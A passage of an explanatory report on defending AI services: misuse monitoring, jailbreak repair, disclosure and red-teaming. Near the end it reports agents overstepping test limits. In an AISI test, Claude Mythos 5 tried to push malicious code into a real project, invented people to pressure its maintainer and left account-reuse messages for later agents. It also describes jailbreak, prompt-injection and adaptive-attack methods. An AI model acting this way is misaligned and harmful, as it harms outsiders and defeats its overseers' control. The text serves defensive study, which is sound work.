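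Monitoring is slower than blocking because it works on records of past activity, but it can connect exchanges, sessions and accounts. This helps most when an attacker has a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works on most forbidden requests in a domain, because the filter may then pass every exchange. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* that an automated technique can find universal jailbreaks in the best-defended systems. This is a good reason not to judge each exchange alone.

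### From a log entry to a suspended account

For each exchange, the service logs the text, the time, the account, any tool calls, the filters' scores, and which versions of the model and filters were running. Investigators can later use the versions to work out which weakness an attack exploited and whether it still exists. The operator also has to decide how long to keep the log. If it keeps each entry for 30 days, the period Anthropic allows for its most capable models, the log never contains a whole project that a user spreads over three months.

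Software then searches the log for signs of misuse. It can use filter scores that were too low to block anything and simple facts such as 10,000 requests in one night. Since June 2026, Anthropic has also had Claude assess its own conversations. After each reply, the service adds a short instruction, and Claude reports whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves, whether Claude refused, and how urgently a person should review the conversation, with a one-sentence explanation. This takes little extra computation because the model has already processed the conversation.

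*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) compared these assessments with those of a stronger classifier. On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that the classifier rated potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. These percentages measure agreement with the classifier, so they leave out any harm that both missed. On a service with 10 million conversations a day, a 1% false-positive rate means about 100,000 mistaken flags, far more than people could read, so reviewers have to start with the most urgent conversations.

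O'Shei (2026), in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, objects that a prompt that gets the model to cooperate may also distort its self-assessment. A separate classifier is at least isolated from that prompt. Zhang and colleagues report that self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods missed, so it does add something. But this doesn't answer the objection, because a jailbreak that also corrupted the assessment would go unflagged. Anthropic sensibly uses self-assessment alongside its other classifiers.

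The next step is to group the flags by account. Suppose a service has a million accounts, 100 of which somebody is misusing, and each account has 100 exchanges a month. The software flags 10% of exchanges on a misused account and 0.1% on an ordinary one. If the operator investigates every account with at least one flag, it has to look at about 95,000 ordinary accounts to find the 100 it wants. If it waits for three flags, and the flags are independent, the numbers are

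ordinary accounts: 999,900 × 0.00015 = 150

misused accounts: 100 × 0.998 = 100

The share of investigations that are justified rises from 0.1% to 40%, and the operator misses almost nobody.

Real flags are not independent, because some people do work that resembles misuse every day. Suppose 1,000 of the million accounts belong to toxicologists and security testers, and the software flags 5% of their exchanges. About 880 of them will reach three flags in a month. The operator now has about 1,130 accounts to investigate, and only 9% of the investigations are justified. Counting flags can't distinguish these professionals from people misusing the service, so a person has to look at what each account is doing.

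The reviewer reads the flagged exchanges, compares them with the rest of the account's activity and chooses a response. A warning is enough for someone who may not have known the rules, although an attacker who receives one learns that the operator has noticed. The operator can go further than a warning, without suspending the account, by removing the feature the user is abusing. Anthropic, for instance, can disable its computer-use tool, which lets Claude operate a computer, for accounts that show signs of misuse. A suspended user needs a way to appeal, since reviewers make mistakes.

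### How delay turns into harm

Each of these steps takes time, and the user can carry on until the last one. Suppose an attacker sends r harmful requests a day and the model answers a share s of them. The software flags each harmful request with probability q, the operator opens a case after k flags, and the review takes d days. On average, the number of harmful answers before suspension is

s × (k/q + r × d)

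The first term in the brackets is the number of requests it takes to collect k flags. The second is the number the attacker sends while the case waits for a reviewer.

Say the attacker sends 40 harmful requests a day, the model answers a quarter of them, the software flags 10%, the operator waits for three flags, and the review takes two days. The table shows the result, along with the effect of changing one thing at a time:

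| Case | Requests before suspension | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 30 + 80 = 110 | 27.5 |
| Software flags 20% | 15 + 80 = 95 | 23.8 |
| Review takes half a day | 30 + 20 = 50 | 12.5 |
| Attacker automates, 4,000 requests a day | 30 + 8,000 = 8,030 | 2,007.5 |
| Same attacker, limited to 100 requests a day | 30 + 200 = 230 | 57.5 |

Doubling the detection rate helps much less here than speeding up the review. The automated attacker still triggers a case after only 30 requests, and almost all the harm happens while the case is waiting. A limit on requests, or an automatic hold on accounts that collect flags unusually fast, therefore does more good than a better detector. The hold will also stop some innocent customers from working until somebody reviews their case, so it suits a fast-moving account better than a slow one.

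Real investigations can take longer than two days. In 2025, suspected state-sponsored attackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to try to break into roughly thirty organisations. According to Anthropic's November 2025 report, the company investigated for ten days and closed accounts as it identified them. Closing the first account immediately may alert the attackers before the company has found their other accounts, but each day it waits gives the attackers more time.

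Monitoring can't replace blocking when one answer is enough to do serious harm, as it might be with a weapon. In the example, a quarter of requests are answered, so the attacker gets the first harmful answer after four requests on average, long before the third flag. Suspension would then come too late, and only a real-time filter could help. Monitoring is better suited to fraud, hacking campaigns and other misuse that needs many exchanges.

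### Suspended users who come back

Suspension also has less effect if the attacker can register again. The attacker in the first row of the table lasts 2.75 days before suspension. If opening a new account takes an hour, the suspension takes up about 1.5% of the attacker's time. If it takes a week, the attacker can work only 28% of the time (2.75 days out of every 9.75). In the GAO test, investigators got their plans even though the safeguards included suspending accounts.

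An operator can make it harder for suspended users to return by requiring a phone number or payment card and checking whether a new account shares one with a suspended account. If it does, the operator can monitor the new account more closely from the start. Shared details suggest that the same person holds both accounts but don't prove it, because families share cards and library visitors share computers. Requiring these details also excludes some people who have good reasons to stay anonymous, and a determined attacker can buy a new phone number.

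Attackers can also avoid registering at all. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports a November 2026 warning from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which partly attributed the falling cost of attacks to the availability of hacking software "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". An API is the connection through which other software uses a model, and these resellers sell access to it without permission. Hundreds of customers may then appear to the operator as one, so it may mix up unrelated people's requests when it groups them by account. Suspending the account interrupts all of them, but only until the reseller opens or steals another.

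Stolen access is even harder to detect, because the account belongs to a real customer with a good record. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) notes that the theft of business customers' credentials is difficult to detect without monitoring traffic for abnormal behaviour. Operators can look for this by comparing an account's current activity with its own past. If an accountancy firm that normally summarises tax rules begins probing other companies' networks at three in the morning, somebody else may be using its password. The operator should then cancel the stolen credentials and call the firm rather than suspend the account, which would punish the victim.

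Verified access helps operators avoid repeatedly flagging professionals for legitimate work. In the earlier example, these professionals made up 880 of the 1,130 accounts under investigation. If the operator has already vetted them, it can compare their activity with the work they described instead of treating every mention of a toxin as suspicious. Banks' security teams also need this kind of access. According to ICAEW, a professional body for accountants, OpenAI has given organisations including UK banks access to GPT-5.5 Cyber, its specialist security model. Operators still need to monitor vetted accounts in case somebody steals them.

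Monitoring and repairing a public service doesn't affect people who download an open model and run it on their own computers, because no operator can log their use or suspend their accounts. Better monitoring may therefore move some attackers elsewhere without stopping them, but it still protects the service's users and keeps attackers from using its model.

### Monitors that read the model's activity

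The activation probe described earlier scores how strongly an exchange resembles known harmful ones. Anthropic is now also building monitors on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text. Because a probe scores one kind of harm, the text might point to a problem that nobody had trained a probe to find.

Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, gives the main reason for wanting them. Developers have so far monitored models largely by reading their replies and written reasoning, but newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. OpenAI has also reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. An agent hiding a forbidden action may leave no sign of it in its text.

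These monitors already run in production at Anthropic, but Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. One difficulty is that a translation can read well and still be wrong, and there is no original sentence to check it against. For now, an alarm is a good reason for a person to review the conversation but not to close an account automatically, and the absence of an alarm is only weak evidence that nothing is wrong.

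Other monitors have limits too. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that many monitoring techniques are new, that researchers know little about how well they work, and that some of the most useful could become less effective as AI develops. As with probes, operators who rent a model depend on its developer to run any monitor that reads the model's activations.

### Who reads the conversations

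People tell assistants about illnesses, debts and failing marriages. A log complete enough to reveal an attacker who works slowly will contain these details too. An employee might read it out of curiosity, a thief might steal it, or a court might demand it. Some people, possibly those who most need an answer, will also stop asking about embarrassing subjects if they think somebody may be reading.

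The first way to reduce this loss of privacy is to have people read fewer exchanges. In the earlier example, reviewers who read every exchange on the 1,130 accounts would read 113,000 a month, over 100,000 of them from innocent users. If they began with only the flagged exchanges, they would read about 6,000. The operator can also hide names until a reviewer needs them, record who opened which conversation, and delete the text on a fixed date while keeping the flags for longer. Keeping the flags lets the operator notice a pattern over several months, but once the text is deleted, reviewers can't check whether the old flags were right.

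Business customers often want the provider to store nothing at all (zero data retention). That protects trade secrets and patients' records, but it also leaves the provider without the history it needs for account-level monitoring. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a compromise, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, developed with more than 100 customers. The records stay in cloud storage that the customer controls. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* that the system, which entered public beta in November, can still help customers spot misuse spread across many requests.

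*Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes a system in which the customer investigates anything that is flagged. This works well when a stranger has stolen an employee's password, because the customer wants to catch the thief and knows what its employees normally do. It works less well if the customer is misusing the model. Misuse spread over several customers may also be harder to connect when each keeps its own records. The system mainly protects the company's privacy, since an employee who asks Claude about a medical condition at work may now be leaving a record with the employer.

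The arrangement doesn't help people who use a chatbot at home, because they have no cloud storage of their own for this purpose. Their privacy depends on how long the operator keeps conversations and how strictly it controls who reads them.

### Repairing a weakness

Suspending an account leaves the weakness in place for the next person who finds it. Once reviewers have discovered a new jailbreak, the developer can retrain a filter to recognise it, but one example is very little to train on. In *Rapid Response* (2024), Peng and colleagues used a language model to generate many variants of each observed jailbreak and trained an input filter on the variants. Using one example of each attack strategy, their best method reduced the share of attempts that succeeded by a factor of more than 240 for the same kinds of attack and more than 15 for less familiar versions.

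A jailbreak that originally worked 30% of the time would work about 0.1% of the time after a 240-fold reduction, and 2% after a 15-fold reduction. The repair therefore also works against new versions, but considerably less well, and attackers will look for new versions. Peng and colleagues also used a fixed set of attacks, so their result doesn't show how long the repaired filter would keep working against someone who kept revising their attacks.

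Developers now routinely use generated variants to build filters, as Anthropic did with its 2025 classifiers. The company's 2026 threat report describes how it applied the same cycle to whole operations, disrupting each one, using what it learned to strengthen its safeguards, and sharing intelligence with authorities and other companies where appropriate.

Repairs have side effects. When Anthropic redeployed Fable 5 with a new classifier, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. But the new classifier also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. This side effect is acceptable if the weakness was serious and the developer later narrows the filter, as Anthropic did with its biology classifier. If the developer doesn't narrow it, each repair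 leaves the service a little more likely to refuse ordinary requests.

After a repair, testers should repeat the original jailbreak many times. The model's output is partly random, so an attack that used to work three times in ten can easily fail on the first retest even if the repair did nothing. Testers should then try variants that they kept out of the training data, because blocking the training examples may only show that the filter memorised them. They also need to rerun older attacks, in case the retraining has reopened a weakness that an earlier repair had closed, and measure how often the model refuses harmless requests that resemble the attack.

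The developer can then try the new filter in shadow deployment, running it on real traffic and recording its decisions without acting on them. Running the filter over the stored log may also reveal other accounts that had been using the jailbreak for weeks before anyone noticed, which reviewers can then investigate. A service that stores nothing can't search past traffic this way, which is another drawback of zero retention.

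### Reports from outside the company

Outsiders find many weaknesses before the operator does. Software security has well-established rules for handling them. The finder reports the flaw privately, the company gets a fixed period to repair it, often 90 days, and the finder then publishes. The deadline keeps pressure on the company, and the secrecy protects users in the meantime. *From bugs to bypasses*, published by AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre in September 2025, explored how far this approach could work for AI.

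Much of the practice for reporting and publishing software bugs also applies to jailbreaks, but the rules have to allow for some differences. A jailbreak may work only one time in five, while a bug usually either works or doesn't, so a report should include how many times the finder tried the jailbreak. Publishing the details of a bug is fairly safe once a patch has removed it, but retraining a model doesn't guarantee that a jailbreak is gone, and a published jailbreak may help attackers write a variant or attack another company's model. It therefore makes sense to publish the kind of weakness and the result but keep the exact text private for longer.

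The company also has to decide which reports to handle first. Anthropic has pointed out that there is no agreed way to describe how severe a jailbreak is, and has published a draft framework for cybersecurity. According to SecurityBrief UK, the framework reserves the label "severe" for techniques that give attackers something they can't easily get elsewhere, or that let them carry out a harmful task with much less skill, time or money. This standard is better than judging by how alarming the answer looks, but applying it takes an expert who knows what attackers can already do.

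AISI reports its findings directly to the companies. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes how AISI's red team, which attacks systems with permission to find their weaknesses, got hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT in about six hours. Xander Davies, who leads such work there, said the companies "try to fix it, report something back to us". Private researchers have less influence, and how their reports are handled depends on the company.

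Grok is an example of a slow repair. The security company Adversa AI found that a prepared web page could make the assistant leak a user's name, rough location, subscription tier and prompts from the current conversation. According to Gridinsoft's *Grok Cryptographic Context Injection Could Leak Chat History*, Adversa reported the flaw to Grok's developer on 3 June 2026 and could still reproduce it on 19 August, 77 days later. Gridinsoft found no public confirmation of a fix. It describes the leak as a controlled demonstration and not a confirmed mass breach, so its account gives no evidence that attackers stole anyone's data.

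Seventy-seven days is within the 90 that software researchers often allow, but it is a long time to leave private conversations exposed. A lasting repair may well have been difficult, since no developer has a complete remedy for prompt injection. But a developer can usually take temporary measures much sooner, such as switching off the affected feature or restricting where the assistant can send data. Publication presumably put pressure on Grok's developer, but it also revealed to attackers that the weakness was still there.

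Companies can pay bounties for private reports of jailbreaks, which gives people who find one a reason to tell the company instead of selling it or posting it online. A continuing bounty is more useful than a single contest before release, because each new model or filter may bring new weaknesses. Anthropic also accepts reports of cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5 through HackerOne, which runs reporting programmes for others.

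Automation may soon find more of these weaknesses than paid outsiders do. In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of building an internal method that could find jailbreaks in its chemical and biological weapons filters at least as well as its hundreds of bounty participants combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) declares the goal complete in October, after a comparison with bounties on the biological weapons filters that ran from 20 April to 11 September. This is the company's judgement of its own system, and a method that matches the participants' total may still miss some of the jailbreaks they found. An automated attacker can test every repair the same night, but the bounty still brings in people who think of attacks that the automated attacker's designers didn't.

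## Simulated attacks before release

Before releasing a service, an operator can have a red team of people or programs look for its weaknesses rather than wait for strangers to find them. How much the operator learns depends largely on what it decides before testing starts.

### A plan for a benefits chatbot

Suppose a government office wants to launch a chatbot that answers questions about housing benefit. Once a claimant logs in, the chatbot can look up their file, which holds their address, income, medical letters and correspondence from their landlord. The office has six testers for two weeks.

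It should start by naming particular harms and attackers, because testers who are told only to "break it" can't know when they have succeeded. The office might choose these:

| Harm | Attacker | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot reveals another person's file | A violent former partner who knows the claimant's name and date of birth | One true fact from a file that doesn't belong to the logged-in account |
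| The chatbot misleads a claimant | A swindler whose letter, with hidden instructions in it, ends up in the file | A reply that gives the swindler's phone number as the office's own |
| The chatbot helps somebody cheat | A claimant who wants to hide income | Advice that would get a false claim past the office's checks |

The office should fill in the last column before the test, since afterwards it will be tempted to call an awkward result harmless.

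When a harm takes an attacker many steps, the office has to decide which ones to test. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes how the company and biosecurity experts divided the making of a biological weapon into stages. They looked for steps that an attacker can't skip, that different kinds of attacker share, and where AI would help most. The office could do the same on a small scale. The former partner mainly needs a current address from the file, so testers should spend most of their time on addresses.

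The six testers might be two caseworkers, a fraud investigator, someone from a domestic abuse charity and two security specialists. Three of them get only a login and the public page, as a claimant would. The other three also get the system prompt, the list of tools and the filters' scores.

The testers attack a copy of the service that contains 500 invented claimants and is not connected to the real files or to outgoing email. Each invented file includes details that exist nowhere else, such as a made-up street name, so a short program can search every reply for leaks. The program will miss a paraphrased leak, such as "she lives near the old harbour", so people also read a sample of the replies. The testers record failed attempts as well, because ten successes in 20 attempts is a very different result from ten in 20,000.

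Two people grade each apparent success without knowing who made the attack, and a third settles disagreements. The office repeats every successful attack 20 times to see how reliably it works, then fixes the weakness, preferably in ordinary software. If the lookup tool takes the claimant's number from the login and not from the model, no prompt can make it fetch another claimant's file. No fix fully stops hidden instructions in letters, but the office can at least have its software replace any phone number in a reply that isn't on an approved list.

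After the repairs, the testers repeat the old attacks and try new variations. A newcomer should join them, because people who have spent two weeks on a system tend to keep trying whatever nearly worked. The office also asks the chatbot a few hundred ordinary questions, such as whether a gift from one's mother counts as income, to check that it still answers legitimate questions. For example, it should be able to discuss undeclared income with someone who is trying to declare it.

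### Choosing the attackers

Different testers find different weaknesses:

| Testers | Tend to find | Tend to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Subject experts | Dangerous or false answers that a layperson wouldn't recognise | Technical tricks from outside their field |
| Crowds paid by bounty | Odd ideas, because many people try different things | Harms that earn no prize, and weaknesses that take inside knowledge to find |
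| Automated attackers | Variations on an attack, tried thousands of times and again after every repair | Harms that the program's judge can't recognise |
| Scanners | Known weaknesses that nobody has fixed | New attacks |
| Government institutes | Complicated weaknesses, especially those that bear on national security | Everyday harms, and products they can't get access to |

A scanner is the cheapest of these. Garak, a free program from the chipmaker NVIDIA, sends a model a library of known attacks and uses small programs called detectors to check the replies for signs that an attack worked. The benefits office could run it overnight. Garak mostly uses fixed attacks that don't adapt to the model's replies, so a clean result means only that the attacks in the library failed or that the detectors missed the ones that succeeded.

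An automated attacker revises its attacks in a loop while a second language model judges the replies. Microsoft's free PyRIT toolkit supplies the parts for building such a loop. The judge is usually the weak point, because the attacker will become very good at getting whatever replies the judge scores highly, even if they are confident nonsense.

Large developers use a lot of computing power to run these loops. NeuralTrust, a security company, reports that OpenAI spent over 700,000 hours of chip time searching for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6, which would have taken a single chip about 80 years. That figure doesn't show how varied the attacks were, and a person with a new idea might need only an afternoon to find an attack the program would never try.

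It makes sense to combine public bounties with specialist testing teams. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that public bounties bring in many varied findings, while specialist teams find subtle weaknesses that take deep technical knowledge to detect. This is based on the company's experience, not a controlled comparison.

### How OpenAI tested ChatGPT Agent

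In July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent, which could browse the web, run code and read files in a user's connected accounts. OpenAI had no definite evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but chose to treat it as if it could.

The company recruited 16 testers, all with PhDs relevant to biosafety and experience of earlier tests of this kind. They attacked a pre-release version of the agent with early versions of its filters. Their goal was to score as highly as possible on a rubric listing the specific information a weapon-maker would want. They submitted 110 sets of conversations that they considered unsafe. They also flagged 69 that they thought were safe but worth reviewing, including 25 in which the agent had been too cautious.

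Of these 179 submissions, 16 exceeded OpenAI's internal risk thresholds. In each case, OpenAI either fixed the cause or decided on review that its rules allowed the content, but it doesn't report how many cases had each outcome. These figures can't be used to calculate an attack success rate, because testers submitted only the conversations they thought worth showing and OpenAI doesn't report how many attempts they made.

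FAR.AI, a separate research organisation, spent 40 hours over two weeks testing the system and found three partial vulnerabilities, which got past some of the safeguards but not all. It warned that the system relied heavily on monitoring the agent's reasoning and tool use, which could become a single point of failure. VentureBeat mistakenly reported the 40 hours as the time given to the 16, whom it described as security researchers.

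Over four rounds of attack and repair, the UK's AISI found seven universal attacks that also worked on early versions of ChatGPT Agent. OpenAI fixed all seven and planned to send AISI the updated system for more testing, but AISI had not yet tested the final repairs when the system card came out.

OpenAI also tested whether ChatGPT Agent would help a beginner, with a comparison group, which GAO's covert test lacked. People with scientific training outside biology took hour-long quizzes about producing anthrax or the toxin abrin, using either the agent or a search engine and other ordinary resources. On abrin, the average score was 44.7% without the agent and 50.5% with it. On anthrax, the average was 37.8% without the agent and 36.9% with it.

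OpenAI concluded that the agent had no large effect in this setting. A moderate effect remains possible, because each group had only 33 to 48 people. For abrin, the published margins of error allow for anything from a small loss to a gain of about 15 percentage points. An hour is also short compared with the weeks or months OpenAI expects an attacker to need.

The campaign also tested OpenAI's account reviewers. OpenAI sent two days of the red team's traffic through its normal account review process, and the reviewers banned every tester who had been active. This result is reassuring about aggressive attackers like these testers, but less so about patient ones.

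### A public challenge in February 2025

In Anthropic's first trial of the classifiers described by Sharma and colleagues, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more over two months trying to get past them for a prize of up to $15,000. To win, they had to find one jailbreak that got answers to all ten forbidden questions, and nobody did. The trial used the early prototype, which refused too many ordinary requests to be usable, so the result is weak evidence of how well a practical filter would work.

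Willison, a software developer, was disappointed by the rules. He argued that a jailbreak that worked on only some of the ten questions would still have revealed a worrying gap.

Anthropic then opened a demonstration to the public from 3 to 10 February, with eight questions. The 339 active participants had more than 300,000 exchanges with the system, which withstood attacks for five days. By the end, four people had passed all eight levels, and Anthropic judged that one of them had used a truly universal jailbreak.

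The result is therefore four successes or one, depending on the definition. The success rate was about one in 85 if measured by participant, and a tiny fraction if measured by exchange. Any of these figures is enough to show a developer that a determined crowd can beat the filter.

Counting only universal jailbreaks is easier to justify for weapons than for most other harms. If a weapon-maker needs help with dozens of steps, a trick that works on one question is little help. OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) accordingly asked for a single prompt that would get the AI to answer all ten of its questions. But at the benefits office, leaking one address is enough to do the harm, and a campaign that counted only universal attacks would miss a trick that did so.

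### Why inside knowledge helps

When a service refuses a request, an outsider learns very little about why. Suppose it has three safeguards, and each new idea has a one in ten chance of getting past any one of them. Someone who sees only the final reply has to beat all three at once. If the chances are independent, this takes on average

10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 attempts

A tester who can switch on three safeguards one at a time needs about ten attempts to get past each, or 30 in all, and can then try to combine the three methods. The combined attack may fail, so the tester still has to try it with all the safeguards running. Access to a filter's scores also helps. If a revised prompt lowers the score from 0.95 to 0.70, the filter may still block it, but the tester knows the revision was an improvement.

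OpenAI and Anthropic gave government testers this kind of access. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), AISI received unreleased safeguards, models with some of their protections removed, the company's internal rules on biological misuse and the written reasoning of its monitoring models. OpenAI also switched off selected safeguards and the system that bans accounts. Anthropic gave AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), models ranging from unprotected to fully protected, along with design documents, lists of known weaknesses and live classifier scores.

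AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports between May and August 2025, while the two teams met about once a week. Some reports described configuration mistakes that let harmful material in or out without any check. Anthropic redesigned its safeguards after the government testers found a universal jailbreak, because a patch would have stopped only that attack.

Towards the end of the work with OpenAI, finding a universal attack took sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings, so an ordinary attacker would probably have been banned before finding one. Tests with inside access may therefore exaggerate the danger, but the access also partly makes up for the testers' shortage of time, since real attackers have years and can share what they learn. The benefits office should report its two groups' results separately, because the outsiders' results are closer to what it would face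 in the first week.

CAISI's work with OpenAI depended more on combining skills. The centre had early access to ChatGPT Agent and continued to test it after release. It found two ordinary security flaws that at first seemed impossible to exploit, then combined them with an attack on the agent itself. The combined attack worked about half the time and could have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

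In 2026 the US government extended its pre-release testing to Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, the developer of Grok. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in August the White House also completed a framework for testing how well advanced models can hack. Both this framework and the British arrangement are voluntary, so a company that expects a bad result can decline the test. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that AISI has no legal power to make companies share their models and relies on their goodwill.

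### When a test reaches real people

In July 2026 AISI tested agents' hacking ability by asking them to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. It gave them internet access so that they could download tools, and switched off the developers' safeguards against hacking to measure the most the models could do.

UK AISI's *Incident Report* records 10 runs out of 122 in which an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. In the worst case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and invented several people to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. AISI has found no resulting harm, but acknowledges that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that this depended on somebody being alert.

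Nine of the ten runs were among the 43 with Mythos 5, and one was among the 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. None of the incidents occurred in the 44 runs with the other five models. The runs were not independent, so the 21% rate for Mythos 5 is not a reliable estimate of how often it does this. One agent left public messages with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them.

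The behaviour began on 25 July. AISI's security team noticed it on 28 July, when general monitoring picked up data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. The team stopped every run within an hour of the alert.

The institute identifies several causes in its own design. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone, and nobody was watching the runs live. In some runs, faulty instructions led the agent to wrongly believe that the task had no permitted solution. The faulty instructions can't be the whole explanation, because agents also misbehaved in runs where they had what they needed to solve the task properly.

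Perhaps the model thought the maintainer was part of the exercise. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) replayed the situation in simulation and found that Mythos 5 often reasoned this way, but on invalid grounds. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly. Testers therefore can't rely on a model's understanding of an exercise to keep its actions within it.

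Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a related problem in hacking tests run by one of the company's partners, in which Claude models got into real systems in four cases. The partner had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but had left the connection open by mistake. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 records. The fourth happened in January but was not discovered until August, which shows that reading the records afterwards offers little protection.

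In Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company admits that in those cases it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It now asks outside organisations that run hacking tests on its less protected models to do the following:

- Run the test in a sealed environment with no internet access by default, and check the seal before every evaluation.
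- Let the model try to escape beforehand, under close supervision, and repair whatever it finds.
- Confirm that the task can be solved.
- State the limits as instructions. "You should not access the internet" is better than "You do not have internet access", which may be false and give the model a reason to treat real systems as pretend ones.
- Have a monitor watch each run and end it if the model goes outside the limits.

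AISI reached much the same conclusions. It paused its riskiest hacking tests, and by 1 October it had tightened internet access, added live monitoring and changed how it designs tests, according to UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). It then resumed most of its work. The institute now holds that a test environment must prevent models from causing harm "regardless of whether they behave as expected" (UK AISI, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, 2026).

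Real attackers have internet access, so a test in a sealed environment may underestimate what they could do with the same model. Testers can make the test more realistic by copying the websites and tools an agent needs into the sealed network. Where that isn't enough, both AISI and Anthropic allow internet access if there is a good reason for it.

The benefits chatbot is far less capable than these agents, but testing it could also affect outsiders. A tester who plants a letter with hidden instructions in a real claimant's file might forget to remove it, and the chatbot could read it out months later. This risk is another reason to use invented claimants.

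### Red-teaming for show

A company can also hire a red team mainly so it can announce that it did. In 2024, Feffer and colleagues argued that presenting red-teaming as the answer to every risk comes close to "security theater". If the company picks the testers, limits what they may attack and keeps the results to itself, outsiders can't tell a thorough test from an easy one.

The ChatGPT Agent system card partly supports this criticism. OpenAI says that several security organisations attacked the agent with prompt injections, but doesn't give the number of testers or their success rate. It withholds the attacks and the resulting fixes to avoid helping future attackers. Other companies have published less. Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent* reports that xAI was sharply criticised for releasing Grok 4 without any safety results, though some of the critics worked for its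 competitors.

Companies can reply that a private test still protects the public, since OpenAI would have fixed AISI's seven attacks whether or not it published the number. Publishing working attacks is also dangerous. And OpenAI included some results that a company that only wanted to look good would probably have left out. In one test, attackers tried to make the agent fetch private data and send it to them. ChatGPT Agent resisted 67% of these attempts, while an older OpenAI agent had resisted 75%. *Risky Business*, from NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praises the card and the outside testing for giving valuable transparency about the agent's limitations.

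This is a good reason to keep the text of attacks secret, but not the scope of the tests or the counts. An attacker gains almost nothing from learning how many people tested a service, for how long, with what access, and how many of their attempts succeeded before and after the repairs. OpenAI published much of this for biology but little for prompt injection, which is the greater worry for an office whose chatbot reads other people's letters. Before renting a model, the office could ask for the missing figures in confidence. It could also publish its own three definitions of success, with the number of attempts and successes for each.

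## What a test result shows

A developer might answer the benefits office's request by reporting that 1% of attacks on its model succeeded. The office can't tell whether that rate is good until it knows what the attackers could do after a failed attempt, what counted as success, and how many attempts they made.

### Fixed attacks and attackers who adapt

A static test runs a fixed list of known attacks. It is cheap and easy to repeat, but it is a poor measure of security because the developer may have trained or tuned the safeguard on similar attacks. An adaptive attack is harder to withstand because the attacker studies the specific defence and revises each attempt based on how the last one failed.

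Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, attacked twelve published defences this way. The designers of most of them had reported attack success rates near zero. Against adaptive attacks, the success rate (here the share of test cases in which the attacker reached the goal) was above 90% for most:

| Family | What the defences do | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
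| Prompting (3 defences) | Add instructions, mark text or repeat the user's request | 95% to 99% |
| Training (3) | Train the model on examples of attacks | 96% to 100% |
| Filters (4) | Have a separate classifier look for attacks | 71% for one, 90% to 94% for the others |
| Secret checks (2) | Run a hidden check that the attacker isn't supposed to know about | Every case for one; 76% for the other, or 95% once the attacker knew its design |

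The table doesn't rank the families, because the researchers largely kept the test that each defence's designers had used.

For the defences against prompt injection, Nasr and colleagues also ran the standard fixed attack from AgentDojo, the benchmark of simulated office tasks. These are the success rates for some of the defences on two models:

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive | GPT-5 Mini, fixed attack | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive |
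|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Repeating the user's request | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| PromptGuard (filter) | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| PIGuard (filter) | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |

On GPT-5 Mini the fixed attack never worked, even with no defence. A company that added PromptGuard to this model could truthfully have reported a perfect score against that attack, although the filter made no difference to the adaptive one. Spotlighting and PIGuard cut the adaptive attack's success rate from 75% to about 50%. With 80 test cases, chance could easily produce a gap of six points but is very unlikely to produce one of 26. PIGuard also reduced the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 72% to 54%. Nasr and colleagues expect that an attack with a larger budget would have beaten GPT-5 Mini too, but they didn't test this.

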